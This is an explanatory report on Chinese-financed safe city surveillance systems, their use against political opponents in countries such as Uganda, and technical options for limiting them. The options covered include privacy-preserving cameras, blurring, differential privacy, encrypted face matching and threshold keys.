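Suppliers offer training along with the equipment. In Guyana, a $37.6 million Exim Bank loan paid for both a Huawei safe city system and staff training, according to AidData. ADF Magazine reports that Jili told Jeune Afrique that China sells complete packages of loans, infrastructure, training and technical assistance. The training and assistance can matter more than camera quality to a police force with few engineers.

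China offers training both in operating command centres and in policing. At the China–Africa summit in Beijing in September 2024, Xi Jinping promised to train 1,000 African police and law enforcement officers over three years. The courses might cover forensic work and traffic accidents, or how Chinese police keep track of dissidents. Even in Mauritius, where much else about the system is known, Kasenally could not establish who had trained the police to use it. She did find a Huawei promotional video in which a deputy police commissioner praised the company, and a Huawei academy at the national university.

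Training is part of a broader diplomatic offer. According to CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal, China does not put military force first in its approach to African security, and it presents that approach as an equal partnership. The journal argues that China could replace Washington as the preferred security partner if it can prove that this differs from what other powers have offered. Chinese loans also come without political conditions, so a borrowing government avoids an argument it might lose at home.

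The timing in Mauritius suited China. In March 2015 an international tribunal ruled against Britain in a case Mauritius had brought in 2010 over a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, the site of the American base on Diego Garcia. Mauritius's relations with Britain and the United States soured, and Kasenally suggests that this made a closer relationship with Beijing attractive just as Huawei's bid arrived. The ruling party had also had ties with the Chinese Communist Party since 1983. This account of the timing is plausible, but nobody involved has said on the record that the quarrel influenced the purchase.

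Chinese lending may also bring China political support. Thibaut cites a study by Raess, Ren and Wagner which found that countries receiving more Chinese official finance on less generous terms voted with China more often at the United Nations, especially if they were democracies. But she also cites a study of Latin America which found that governments already at odds with the United States were more inclined to borrow from China, so loans and votes could be correlated even if the loans did not change how countries voted.

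### How far Beijing directs the trade

Some analysts see the Digital Silk Road as a centrally coordinated strategy, others as a label that officials attach to whatever firms were already doing. The firms' history supports the second view. Huawei and ZTE were expanding in Africa in the early 2000s, more than a decade before the Digital Silk Road had a name. China's government had encouraged companies to go abroad since 1999, but they also had a commercial motive, because rivals already held the rich markets and security concerns later closed some of those markets to them. Huawei earned about $5.8 billion in Africa in 2019. Chinese firms also compete with one another in the same countries, which central coordination would presumably prevent.

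Planning documents also suggest local initiative. One dataset that Thibaut cites contains 21 central government plans related to the Digital Silk Road from 2015 to 2019, and 42 provincial plans from 2021 alone. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) considers buyers' decisions as well as Chinese diplomacy in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, and treats those decisions as a crucial and neglected factor.

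The main evidence for central direction is financial. By Thibaut's account, Huawei has benefited from tens of billions of dollars in state grants, cheap credit and tax breaks. The Exim Bank and the China Development Bank are also state institutions, and they can refuse a loan. In Mauritius, Huawei made the approach and a state bank later made the deal cheaper. Beijing can influence such sales without planning them, by financing the projects it likes and leaving the rest to find money elsewhere. This gives it less control than a master plan would, but it would be enough to keep a favoured exporter ahead of a rival with no bank's backing.

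### Purchases without cheap credit

Finance cannot explain every sale. The trade study found that the general volume of Chinese aid does not predict who buys surveillance AI. Saudi Arabia is rich enough not to need a 2% loan, yet its sovereign wealth fund entered a $207 million venture with the Chinese AI firm SenseTime. Mauritius agreed to pay an advance and annual fees far greater than anything the Exim Bank lent. Price helps to explain why buyers with their own money still choose Chinese firms. Thibaut reports that Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly list at 20–40% below American ones, partly because state support lowers the firms' costs and partly because they have fought price wars at home. A foreign rival may therefore have to compete with both a lower price and a subsidised loan.

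Loans can also fall through. Cameroon had arranged to borrow $52 million from a Chinese bank, apparently China Construction Bank, for part of the second phase of its facial recognition network. The lender withdrew, and the state debt agency gave no reason, according to Biometric Update's *Cameroon live facial recognition project still trying to identify a banker*. Africa Guinee's *Guinée-Chine* reports that Guinea's government has sought to revise the $20 billion framework inherited from a deposed president. Borrowers also have reason to be cautious about revenue-backed lending, because some Chinese loan agreements route a country's commodity earnings into accounts abroad that the lender controls. In low-income commodity exporters, the balances in these accounts average more than a fifth of a year's payments on public debt to all foreign creditors. Nobody has shown that a safe city loan carries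 such a condition.

Chinese lenders still finance digital infrastructure, and some of the loans are now in yuan. In March 2026 Cameroon authorised an Exim Bank loan of 1.35 billion yuan, about $196 million, for the next phase of its fibre network, according to TXF's *Chexim to fund Cameroon fibre-optic expansion* (2026). But for the stalled cameras, it had turned to the Hong Kong branch of Banco Santander, a Spanish bank. If a European bank will consider lending for a Chinese surveillance system, a supplier of a more private one may not need a state bank of its own, as long as it can find a lender willing to take the buyer's risk and a government willing to ask for a second offer before signing the first.

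## Can cameras serve public safety without identifying people?

Most of the aims that buyers of surveillance systems state do not require identifying anyone, but removing identities from video can make software worse at tasks such as spotting a fight or counting a crowd. In tests, mainly on recorded video, the loss of accuracy has ranged from almost none to enough to leave a detector little better than chance.

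Most of the experiments test anomaly detection, in which software scores each moment of footage by how unusual it looks and alerts an operator when the score is high. The usual measure, AUC, is the percentage chance that the software scores a random abnormal moment above a random normal one. Random guessing would score 50 and a perfect detector 100.

Researchers measure privacy by training a second program to guess private attributes from the protected footage, such as gender, skin colour or whether a face is visible, and averaging its precision. A lower score is better, but even blind guessing scores above zero because some attributes are very common. The score is also a poor substitute for a test of identity, because a program may recognise a man's walk even if it can't detect his skin colour, and detecting that he is a man in uniform is not enough to identify him.

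### Sensors that never record a face

The sensor is the earliest place to remove identity. A thermal array records a coarse map of heat. A time-of-flight sensor sends out pulses of light and measures how long they take to return, which gives shapes and distances but no skin, hair or clothing. An event camera records only changes in brightness.

These sensors give up detail that the software may need. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration*, write that smoking or a minor scuffle is hard to recognise with thermal and time-of-flight sensors, and that an attacker may be able to rebuild a picture from an event camera's output. They are promoting a rival design, so they have a reason to stress these faults, but the sensors do lose detail.

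*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 papers, is more favourable. It ranks methods that work from depth images or body skeletons among the best at hiding people's appearance while keeping accuracy, with skeleton methods recognising about 85% of actions correctly. However, some of these methods need special hardware, and a model trained on depth images may fail on ordinary video.

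Coarse heat sensors suit narrow city jobs, such as counting people on a station platform or detecting a fall. They can't read a number plate or produce a picture of a robbery for a court. But no software update will turn them into facial recognition cameras, and none of the other methods offers that assurance.

### Alerts instead of video

Edge processing uses an ordinary camera but alters the picture inside the device before sending any data. Song and colleagues installed a prototype that looks like a standard dome camera on the ceiling of a public toilet, where people would not accept a normal camera. A small model in the device finds faces and other sensitive areas and adds noise calculated to make an AI model ignore them. The device then converts the picture into a list of numbers and sends only that list to a larger model on a remote server. Staff see a dashboard with the number of people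 present and warnings such as "Smoking Detected", but no video.

Text alerts are a weak basis for settling a dispute, because nobody can check whether a reported fight happened or who started it. *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same institute's next design, which is meant to fix this. The camera records the positions of each person's joints and erases the person's pixels from the frame. It sends a server the empty background, the joint positions and a list of numbers summarising the scene. The server draws moving figures in place of the people, so staff can see one figure push another without seeing a face.

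Both reports come entirely from researchers at TeleAI, the artificial intelligence institute of China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. Work on privacy-preserving design is therefore not confined to the West. A government that asked for such a camera might one day be able to buy it from a Chinese supplier with a Chinese loan.

So far the evidence for these two designs is thin. Neither report gives detection accuracy, a measured rate of leakage or a price. Both state without proof that nobody can reconstruct the original picture, and the earlier one lists stronger formal guarantees as future work. The joint positions are a particular worry because the newer camera numbers each person and follows them from frame to frame, and a sequence of joint positions describes how someone walks. Designers can disguise a walk. In one experiment that Ul Amin and colleagues cite, deforming people's silhouettes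 cut a gait recognition program's success rate from 100% to 1.57%. Song and colleagues describe no such step.

### Blurring, masking and avatars

If staff must see real video, software can obscure the people in it. The software outlines each person in each frame, then blurs the outlined area, blacks it out (masking), scrambles it with encryption or covers it with a cartoon-like avatar.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2025), in *Unmasking Performance Gaps*, applied all four to UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance videos that includes thirteen kinds of abnormal event, such as robbery, assault and vandalism. They then trained and tested four anomaly detectors on each version. The table gives the results for the two steadiest, UR-DMU and PEL4VAD.

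| People in the video | UR-DMU: AUC | UR-DMU: false alarm rate | PEL4VAD: AUC | PEL4VAD: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.9 | 2.4% | 85.2 | 0.35% |
| Blurred | 85.6 | 6.1% | 84.7 | 0.63% |
| Blacked out | 85.1 | 2.7% | 84.5 | 0.22% |
| Replaced by avatars | 84.8 | 1.8% | 84.2 | 0.32% |
| Encrypted | 81.4 | 2.0% | 82.5 | 0.45% |

Blurring or blacking out people lowered these detectors' AUC by less than one point. This drop is smaller than the gap between the scores their developers published for unaltered video and the scores Abdulaziz and Bondarev got when they repeated the test. The detectors evidently rely more on movement and setting than on what people look like. Encryption lowered AUC more because scrambled pixels flicker from frame to frame, which hides the small movements characteristic of assault or shoplifting.

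The false alarms matter more to a control room. With UR-DMU, a team that had 100 a day would have about 256 after blurring. Blacking people out avoided nearly all of that increase. AUC can be misleading on its own. When the researchers blacked people out, the AUC of a third detector, BN-WVAD, rose by a point while its false alarm rate went from 48% to over 99%. It had learned to treat departures from the average picture as suspicious, including badly drawn black shapes. A city that buys such software should ask for both the AUC and the false alarm rate.

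The detectors are mediocre even without blurring. On unaltered video, the two steadier ones had a precision of only about 30%, averaged over strict and lenient settings. Precision would be lower still on a real street, where crimes are much rarer than in this collection. Removing the blur would not solve this problem.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev did not measure how much identity remained. Some can leak because software can blur only the people it finds. In *Privid*, Cangialosi, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) ran a then state-of-the-art detector on footage of a busy street, and it missed 76% of the people. Newer detectors probably miss fewer, but a single clear frame can be enough to identify someone. AI can also sometimes restore a weakly blurred face, a problem that blacking out the face avoids because it leaves no pixels to restore.

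*Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2025) is the broadest comparison, grading eleven methods on privacy, usefulness and practicality. It measures privacy using the attribute score on about 10,000 photographs with eighteen labels, including face, race, disability and type of clothing. For usefulness, it tests whether software can still find people and vehicles. Practicality combines speed, how reliably a method hides everyone, and how well it preserves the rest of the picture.

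| Method | Attribute score | Usefulness for finding people and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the whole image | 50–55 | Worst |
| Blurring, blacking out or encrypting people | 55–59 | Moderate loss, best overall balance |
| Avatars, pixelation or embossing | 59–65 | From moderate loss to almost none |
| Replacing people with invented ones | 64 | Almost no loss |

With equal weights for the three parts of practicality, blacking people out came first, narrowly ahead of pixelation.

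The last row of the table shows a weakness of the attribute score. Replacing every passer-by with a realistic invented person hides identities very well, yet it earned one of the worst privacy scores, close to that of unaltered pictures, because the invented people still have a visible gender, age and skin colour. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge this. Conversely, a low-resolution version scored well although a human viewer could still make out clothing, skin and hair colour. Blacking people out completely lowered the program's precision on gender by only about 1%, probably because nearly every photograph of a person carries a gender label and a blind guess is usually right. These scores help to rank methods, but they do not measure the chance of being recognised.

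Methods that alter the whole image have another disadvantage for police, because nobody can usefully watch a picture that has become coloured noise. In the crime studies, ordinary cameras worked when staff watched them. An officer could probably follow a fight between two blurred or blacked-out figures, though the studies of these privacy methods tested software, not officers.

### Removing identity from stored features

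In many newer video systems, one large model converts a short clip into a list of numbers, called features. Smaller programs then use the features instead of the video itself to recognise actions or flag abnormal events. An operator can also store the features to search later, and they take up far less space than video. But they can still reveal a person's gender, skin colour and clothing.

Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *Privacy Beyond Pixels*, built a small add-on that edits the features and leaves the large model unchanged. They trained it to minimise a weighted combination of three quantities:

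*L* = *L*(change) + *L*(task) − *L*(match)

The last term anonymises the features. Two still frames from the same video show the same people but no movement, so a program matches them mostly by appearance. *L*(match) is the program's error in this matching, and the minus sign means the add-on is trained to increase it. *L*(task) is the error on useful work such as anomaly detection, and *L*(change) is the distance between the old features and the new ones. Keeping that distance small lets the features work for tasks the add-on wasn't trained on.

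On the UCF-Crime videos, this worked better than blurring.

| Model and protection | Anomaly detection (AUC) | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, none | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| Older model, blurred video | 75.7 | 58.7 |
| Older model, edited features | 75.7 | 41.1 |
| Newer model (VideoMAE), none | 85.8 | 70.5 |
| Newer model (VideoMAE), edited features | 85.1 | 49.9 |

With the older model, blurring and feature editing cost the same two points of detection, but editing lowered the attribute score by more than four times as much. (The attribute scores come from a separate collection of photographs, since UCF-Crime has no labels for private attributes.)

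These attribute scores come from still images, and the protection was weaker on video. In one video collection, the add-on lowered the attribute score from 76.4 to 70.5. Blind guessing would have scored 58.3, so the add-on removed only about a third of the program's advantage over guessing.

Fioresi and his colleagues also tested directly whether people could still be identified, which is rare in this research. They used a program to match people by their walk, and its score fell from 69.7 to 53.5 after editing, which is well short of anonymity. Dropping the *L*(change) term lowered the gait score to 26.7, but it also made the features nearly useless for finding when an action starts and ends in a long video, a task outside the add-on's training. Performance on that task fell from 60.8 to 3.8. The software needs movement to recognise behaviour, and that movement includes a person's walk.

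The add-on also resists some attackers better than others. An attacker who could see only its inputs and outputs failed to recover the private attributes, but one who had a copy of it recovered about half of what it had removed. Fioresi and colleagues call the second case typically unrealistic in deployment. That is fair for a thief who steals a database of features, but a police force that runs the system already has a copy of the add-on. If the camera sends ordinary video to a central server before it is edited, anyone with access to that server can use the unedited video.

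### Every fifth frame

A camera that records 25 frames a second produces many almost identical pictures. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the data they need for their purpose, so a designer might keep fewer frames.

*Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested this alone and in combination with other measures. It measured detection on three small collections of footage from fixed cameras, and leakage on 515 clips from a different source. The first three columns of numbers give AUC.

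| Treatment | UCSD Ped1 | UCSD Ped2 | CUHK Avenue | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1 | 92.5 | 83.0 | 70.2 |
| Every fifth frame | 73.0 | 85.9 | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Blurred people | 72.2 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| Every fifth frame, blurred people | 71.0 | 84.3 | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| Blacked-out people | 57.3 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Background removed | 52.2 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 68.2 |

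Aslam and colleagues recommend sampling every fifth frame and blurring the people, which ranked best on accuracy and leakage combined. This lowers AUC by eight to nine points. Nearly all the privacy comes from the blur, since sampling alone lowered the attribute score by little more than a point. This makes sense because one frame shows a face as well as five do. Removing the background was by far the worst option because it left the people in view and removed the setting the software uses to detect odd behaviour.

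Blurring alone lowered detection scores by seven to eleven points here, but by less than one point with the better detectors on UCF-Crime. The most likely reason is the difference in detectors. Aslam and her colleagues used a simple one that learns to redraw normal footage and flags whatever it redraws badly, whereas the detectors in the UCF-Crime study had also learned from examples of crimes. If the detector is the reason, a buyer who wants privacy should buy better detection software before settling for a weaker blur. The "best" combination would also change if the buyer gave more weight to accuracy, as a city that wants to catch assaults might reasonably do.

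One of the four authors also works for Milestone, a Danish firm that makes video management software. So this research involves both universities and companies that already sell to police.

### Counting crowds with noise

Transport planners and crowd managers often need only a count, such as how many people crossed a square today. But an exact count can still reveal an individual's movements, as when a query for people in a red coat at one doorway at 3 a.m. returns one person.

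Differential privacy prevents this by adding measured random noise to answers, so that no one person's presence noticeably changes them. Formally, let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's records. A randomised procedure *A* satisfies the definition if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The smaller the privacy parameter ε, the less any answer can depend on one person.

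Applying this to video is hard because the system would first have to find every person in it, and detectors miss people. Privid, a system built by Cangialosi and his colleagues, avoids the problem by protecting anything that appears on camera at most *K* times, for no longer than ρ each time. The camera owner sets both limits. Privid cuts the video into short pieces of length *c* and runs the analyst's program on each piece without using data from the others. Each piece may add at most *m* to the count. Privid then adds noise to the total and releases only that result.

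One person can then change the total by at most

Δ = *m* × *K* × (1 + ⌈ρ/*c*⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a person is visible at most twice in a day, for up to 60 seconds each time, and the system cuts the video into 10-second pieces that can each add at most 3. An appearance that begins in the last frame of one piece can run into six more, so it touches seven. The largest possible change is 3 × 2 × 7 = 42.

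An honest analyst's program would count this person only twice. The limit is much higher because Privid is designed to guard against dishonest analysts, who might supply a program that adds 3 whenever one particular politician appears and nothing otherwise.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If ε is 1, the scale is 42 and the standard deviation is √2 × 42, or about 59. In a count of 20,000, that is an error of 0.3%, and 99 times out of 100 the error is below 194, or 1%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the politician was there could become at most 73% sure after seeing the answer.

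The example slightly overstates the system's accuracy. A day has 8,640 ten-second intervals, so a cap of 3 per interval limits the daily count to 25,920. A street with 20,000 passers-by would hit the cap at rush hour, and the count would be too low. Raising the cap to 10 fixes this but increases the standard deviation to 198, which is still only 1% of the count.

An analyst could average out the noise by asking the same question many times, so Privid gives every frame a privacy budget and blocks further questions about a frame once its budget is used up. If ten questions share a budget of 1, each gets a tenth, and the standard deviation of the noise in the original example rises from 59 to 594, or 3% of 20,000. A person who passes the camera every day also gets weaker protection in a weekly count, because she appears fourteen times instead of twice. An analyst might learn that she came that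 week, but not on which day.

Cangialosi and colleagues tested Privid on twelve-hour recordings of a campus, a highway and a city street, and on taxi journeys in Porto, Portugal. Privid generally added 1–21% to the error. The loss of accuracy was about 20% for a count of 576 people walking in one direction, and close to zero for the length of a red light, for which the system can black out everything except the light. The noise distorts large totals proportionally much less than small ones. Choosing ρ was also easier than finding every person. On the street where the detector missed 76% of people, software still estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds, which erred on the safe side of the true figure of 270.

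Privid deliberately excludes searches for a stolen car or a missing child because it is designed to hide individuals. It also assumes that the camera owner, who keeps the original video, is honest. It suits a city that wants to share traffic data with planners or shops without letting them track anyone. It does not restrain the police if they own the cameras, and the noise it adds would be too small to hide a growing protest from them.

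### What it costs

Governments compare prices, but the technical studies contain little information about them. Ul Amin and colleagues found that papers on privacy-preserving action recognition rarely report delays or memory use and hardly ever deal with real-time use in cameras. One exception they list is a 42.8-megabyte model that processes 37 frames a second on the device, which is fast enough for ordinary video. Song and colleagues say their system has extremely low marginal costs because it uses existing cameras, but they give no figures. The comparison below therefore relies partly on calculation.

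The cost of extra hardware is unlikely to decide a contract. Edge processing moves some of the computing from central servers to the street. If this added $1,000 per camera, a figure chosen only for illustration, Kenya's reported spending per camera would rise by about 1% and Egypt's by about 10%. Both increases are much smaller than the benefit of cheap Chinese credit, which can be worth 27–55% of a loan's value. Blurring video on a central server could be cheaper than edge processing because the city could keep its existing cameras, but unblurred video would then cross the network.

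Some privacy-preserving designs need far less bandwidth because they send text alerts instead of video. A high-definition camera typically sends 4 megabits a second, or 43 gigabytes a day, so 2,000 cameras produce about 2.6 petabytes a month. A thousand one-kilobyte alerts total one megabyte. Abidjan laid fibre for its cameras, but a city that sends only alerts could use cheap mobile connections instead.

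Other designs save less.

| Design | Data sent, compared with ordinary video | Main extra burden |
|---|---|---|
| Text alerts only | Almost none | A computer at each camera; no footage for trials |
| Moving figures | Much less, if the background is sent rarely | A computer at each camera and a model on the server |
| Blurred or blacked-out video | About the same | Software that must find every person in every frame |
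| Every fifth frame | Less, but more than a fifth | Lower accuracy |
| Noisy counts | Almost none, if the counting happens near the cameras | Setting and enforcing the privacy budget |

Sampling every fifth frame saves less than four-fifths of the data because compressed video mostly stores the differences between frames, which grow when the frames are further apart. Sending the joint positions of moving figures takes little capacity, about 0.4 megabits a second before compression for ten people with seventeen joints each. The China Telecom design saves the background in PNG, a format that compresses photographs poorly, so sending a new background with every frame could take more capacity than ordinary video.

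A private system could cost more to maintain. Its computers sit on poles, where they have to survive heat, dust and power cuts, and a technician must climb up to replace them when they fail. A broken anonymiser might send clear faces for months unless someone checks, whereas staff notice when a central server's recognition software fails because the alerts stop. Extra false alarms also add to staff costs, since an officer has to look at each one. However, a city that doesn't need recordings as evidence can keep no video, which saves on storage and leaves less to protect from thieves. A city that does need them has to store the originals somewhere and entrust someone with access.

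None of these experiments took place on a police network in Africa, Latin America or South or South-East Asia. Apart from the toilet prototype, they used photographs, recorded footage and taxi data. Detectors do worse in poor light, at a distance and at low resolution. All three conditions are common in public video, and the light is worse where street lighting is scarce. A bidder for Blantyre's proposed camera network could show the city good laboratory results for blurring and for noisy counts, but none of these studies gives a false alarm rate for a Malawian street at night.

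## Can a state be held to limits on a system it runs itself?

To pick a murder suspect out of a crowd, police need software that identifies people, and blurred video or a heat sensor can't do that. But in some countries the public most needs protection from the police themselves. Ordinary encryption doesn't provide it, because the police run the system and hold the key. Any limit on them has to come from the law or from a design that gives someone else part of the control.

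### From catching criminals to following opponents

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond those the government stated when approving it. The South China Morning Post reports that researchers for the Institute of Development Studies found African governments frequently used safe city systems against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited their study, says in the CIVICUS interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify activists, opposition leaders and protesters, and keep monitoring them after the protests end.

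The evidence is uneven. For Zimbabwe, the IDS announcement carried by IPS makes a weaker claim than Wakabi does, reporting only that government critics fear facial recognition targets them. In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated. The placement could be deliberate, but cameras cluster in cities, and if opposition voters do too, that alone could explain the pattern. ADF Magazine reports that cameras spread through the Republic of the Congo's two main cities while the authorities arrested opposition figures and journalists, but nobody has shown that the cameras led to the arrests.

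Uganda is the firmest case because the police themselves confirmed using crime cameras to track down alleged protesters. The government bought $126 million worth of cameras from Huawei in 2019, after a series of killings by unidentified people on motorcycles. Police said the system would slash violent crime, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019), while the opposition politician Ingrid Turinawe called it "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". Human Rights Watch's *Uganda Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023) recounts that in 2020 police confirmed they had used the cameras, with face and number plate recognition, to find and arrest alleged protesters before the 2021 elections. The organisation also documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of alleged protesters in that period.

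A better-known allegation, reported by the Wall Street Journal in August 2019, is that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia track political opponents through their phones. Huawei rejected the newspaper's allegations. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) relays the detail that Huawei invited Ugandan security officials to Algiers in 2017 to study a new video surveillance system, and that one of them said they had discussed "hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security". A report by the campaign group Unwanted Witness, described by Kisakye in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, claims that in 2018 the state hacked into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of the opposition leader Robert Kyagulanyi with Huawei's help. If the claim is true, privacy-preserving cameras would not have protected him,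 because the state got in through his accounts.

Gagliardone, a media scholar in Johannesburg, thinks some of the alarm goes beyond the evidence. He accepts that abuses happen and are more likely under authoritarian governments. But he finds no sign that Chinese finance for communications made African governments more authoritarian or led them to copy China's internet controls. Chinese officials avoided presenting their country as a model. Huawei and ZTE advertised centralised control because it helped sell their systems, but he argues that the reality was chaotic. In Islamabad, Huawei projected a 15% fall in violent crime. Crime fell in 2016 but had risen by 33% by the end of 2018.

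Events have undermined his main example, Ethiopia. The country received almost half of China's $6.8 billion in communications loans to Africa between 2000 and 2016, and he points to its political opening under a new prime minister. But war broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020, a month before his paper appeared. His point about chaos is also less reassuring for opponents than it seems, because a system that produces too many false alerts to be useful on a busy street can still identify known activists at a rally.

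Function creep can happen in a democracy and without a Chinese supplier. San Diego, California, installed "smart streetlights" to help with traffic and monitor air quality, and police later obtained their footage of Black Lives Matter protesters. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the city had published the streetlights' capabilities and its data-sharing agreement with the police, but residents did not expect this use. After press coverage and a campaign by a local coalition, the city council set the funding aside.

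### What the law requires of operators

None of the eleven countries in the IDS study has a legal framework that can balance security against human rights, Wakabi says. Mauritius has a good privacy law, and Uganda has had a data protection act since 2019, but almost all of the countries lack specific laws on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update. The general laws also leave wide exceptions. Uganda's act, for example, allows the state to collect personal data for national security. All eleven countries fail to give citizens adequate redress for errors or abuse, according to the IDS report, as quoted by ADF Magazine. EFF's *Tackling Arbitrary Digital Surveillance in the Americas* (2026) describes similar problems in that region, including poor accountability, weak controls and insufficient legal frameworks.

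Uganda's vehicle tracking system is an example of such a gap. It began in November 2023, and a Russian-registered company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, is to run it with the government for ten years. Motorists knew it as a digital number plate, but a parliamentary inquiry has since established that the plate itself cannot be tracked and that each installation also puts a tracking device with a SIM card inside the vehicle. *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there's no law* (Ludger, 2026), written for Thraets, a group that investigates surveillance, reports that no published rule sets out who may query the system, for what purpose, how long it keeps location histories, or whether it logs queries. The works ministry is also linking the vehicle register to owners' phone numbers and email addresses so that it can reach them when someone tampers with a plate, but this attaches a name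 and contact details to every journey.

*CIPESA Submits Comments to Parliament on Uganda’s Digital Number Plate Project* (Wanyama, 2026) adds that the government has not published a data protection impact assessment. CIPESA, the Ugandan research organisation that Wakabi heads, asks parliament for legal limits on the system's purposes, judicial oversight and independent audits.

Parliament's record on oversight is mixed. In 2023 the deputy speaker sent an inquiry into the project to a classified committee and said that only its members, the security minister, the speaker and the president would see the report. The 2026 inquiry has taken place partly in public, and motorists have learned from it what is in their cars. An oversight body's usefulness can evidently change greatly within a few years, which matters for any technical safeguard that relies on one.

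### Matching faces without reading them

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. If E(*a*) is the encrypted form of a number *a*, a computer can turn E(*a*) and E(*b*) into E(*a* + *b*) or E(*a* × *b*) without learning *a* or *b*. This is nearly all that face matching needs, because a standard similarity score multiplies two templates number by number and adds up the products:

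*s*(*x*, *w*) = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*w*₅₁₂

Here *x* is a passer-by's template and *w* is a template on the watchlist. Checking whether the score exceeds the threshold is awkward because "greater than" is neither addition nor multiplication. In *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026), De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, most of them at the electronics firm LG, replace the comparison with a polynomial that is close to 1 above the threshold and close to 0 below it.

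The design has three parties. An enroller encrypts the watchlist and uploads it to a server. A client photographs a face, converts the image into a template, encrypts the template and sends it to the server. The server compares the template with the watchlist without being able to read either, and returns a result that only the client can decrypt. The result shows whether there was a match or lists the matching entries, but never includes the comparison scores.

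Encryption causes a negligible loss of accuracy. The team compared 50 faces with 44,228 stored templates, about 2.2 million pairs, and the encrypted version disagreed with the ordinary one on a single pair. The encrypted version found 99.4% of the true matches and produced three false ones. It also keeps the ordinary system's weaknesses. At that rate of false matches, a watchlist of 1,000 faces would produce roughly 1.4 false alerts per thousand passers-by.

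Speed used to be the main objection, and for watchlists of moderate size it no longer is.

| Design and equipment | Stored faces | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| De Micheli and colleagues, server processor | 44,228 | 7.1 seconds |
| De Micheli and colleagues, one graphics card | 1,024 | 0.25 seconds |
| De Micheli and colleagues, one graphics card | 65,536 | about 3 seconds |
| De Micheli and colleagues, up to eight cards | 524,288 | under 1 second |
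| IDFace | 1 million | 0.13–0.75 seconds |

A city that scans a million faces a day against about a thousand wanted people would need 250,000 seconds of computing a day on one card. Three cards could do that if people passed at an even rate, but rush hours would require several times as many. The De Micheli timings don't include transmission or encryption at the camera, but the extra equipment would be a small item in a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

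The last row comes from *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), which gains speed by rounding each number in a template to −1, 0 or 1, so that the computer can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The fastest setting takes only twice as long as an unencrypted search, and accuracy falls by less than 1% on standard tests. But the design encrypts only the stored faces, so the server that handles the search receives an unencrypted template of each person in front of the camera. That is reasonable at an office entrance, where the aim is to protect the stored faces of staff from theft. On a street, the same design would expose passers-by who are not on the watchlist while protecting those who are.

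On a street, the passer-by's template therefore needs encrypting too, and how well this protects people depends largely on who holds the key. De Micheli and colleagues give it to the client, and acknowledge that the client and server could together decrypt the whole watchlist. In a normal safe city system, the police would be both client and server. Encryption would restrain them only if an independent body ran the server and held the key. The police would then learn only about matches, provided the cameras also discarded or blurred their video. The independent body would also have to limit the number of searches. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) shows that someone who submits enough invented templates can reconstruct a stored face from yes-or-no answers alone.

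The software matches whoever is on the watchlist. An auditor can't tell a journalist's encrypted face template from a murderer's, so encryption can make an abusive watchlist harder to spot. Somebody has to check each face before it is added.

### Five people and one key

A threshold key gives that power of refusal to several people. It could unlock stored footage, approve additions to the watchlist, or both.

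The mathematics is close to school geometry. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five holders gets a different point on the curve. Three points fix a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. Two holders learn nothing about it, because a parabola through their two points could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. In the better schemes the holders never reassemble the key, because the police could then copy it during the first lawful search and open other files without asking. Instead, each holder does a share of the decryption, and three shares together open one file.

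De Micheli and colleagues name threshold keys as a possible answer to their own problem of key ownership, but leave them for future work. Mathematics also can't say how the holders would behave. Suppose that three of five must agree, that the government demands an abusive search, and that each holder yields with probability *p*, independently of the others. The search goes ahead with probability

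*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders yield. With *p* = 0.3, they are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, or about 16% in total.

| Chance that each holder yields | Abuse succeeds if three of five must agree | Abuse succeeds if all five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
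| 80% | 94% | 33% |

Splitting the key reduces the risk of abuse only if the holders are already fairly independent of the government. If each holder would give in to the government 30% of the time, requiring three of five to agree cuts the risk roughly in half. But if each would give in 80% of the time, abuse becomes more likely than with a single holder, because the government needs only three of the five and can expect to win over four.

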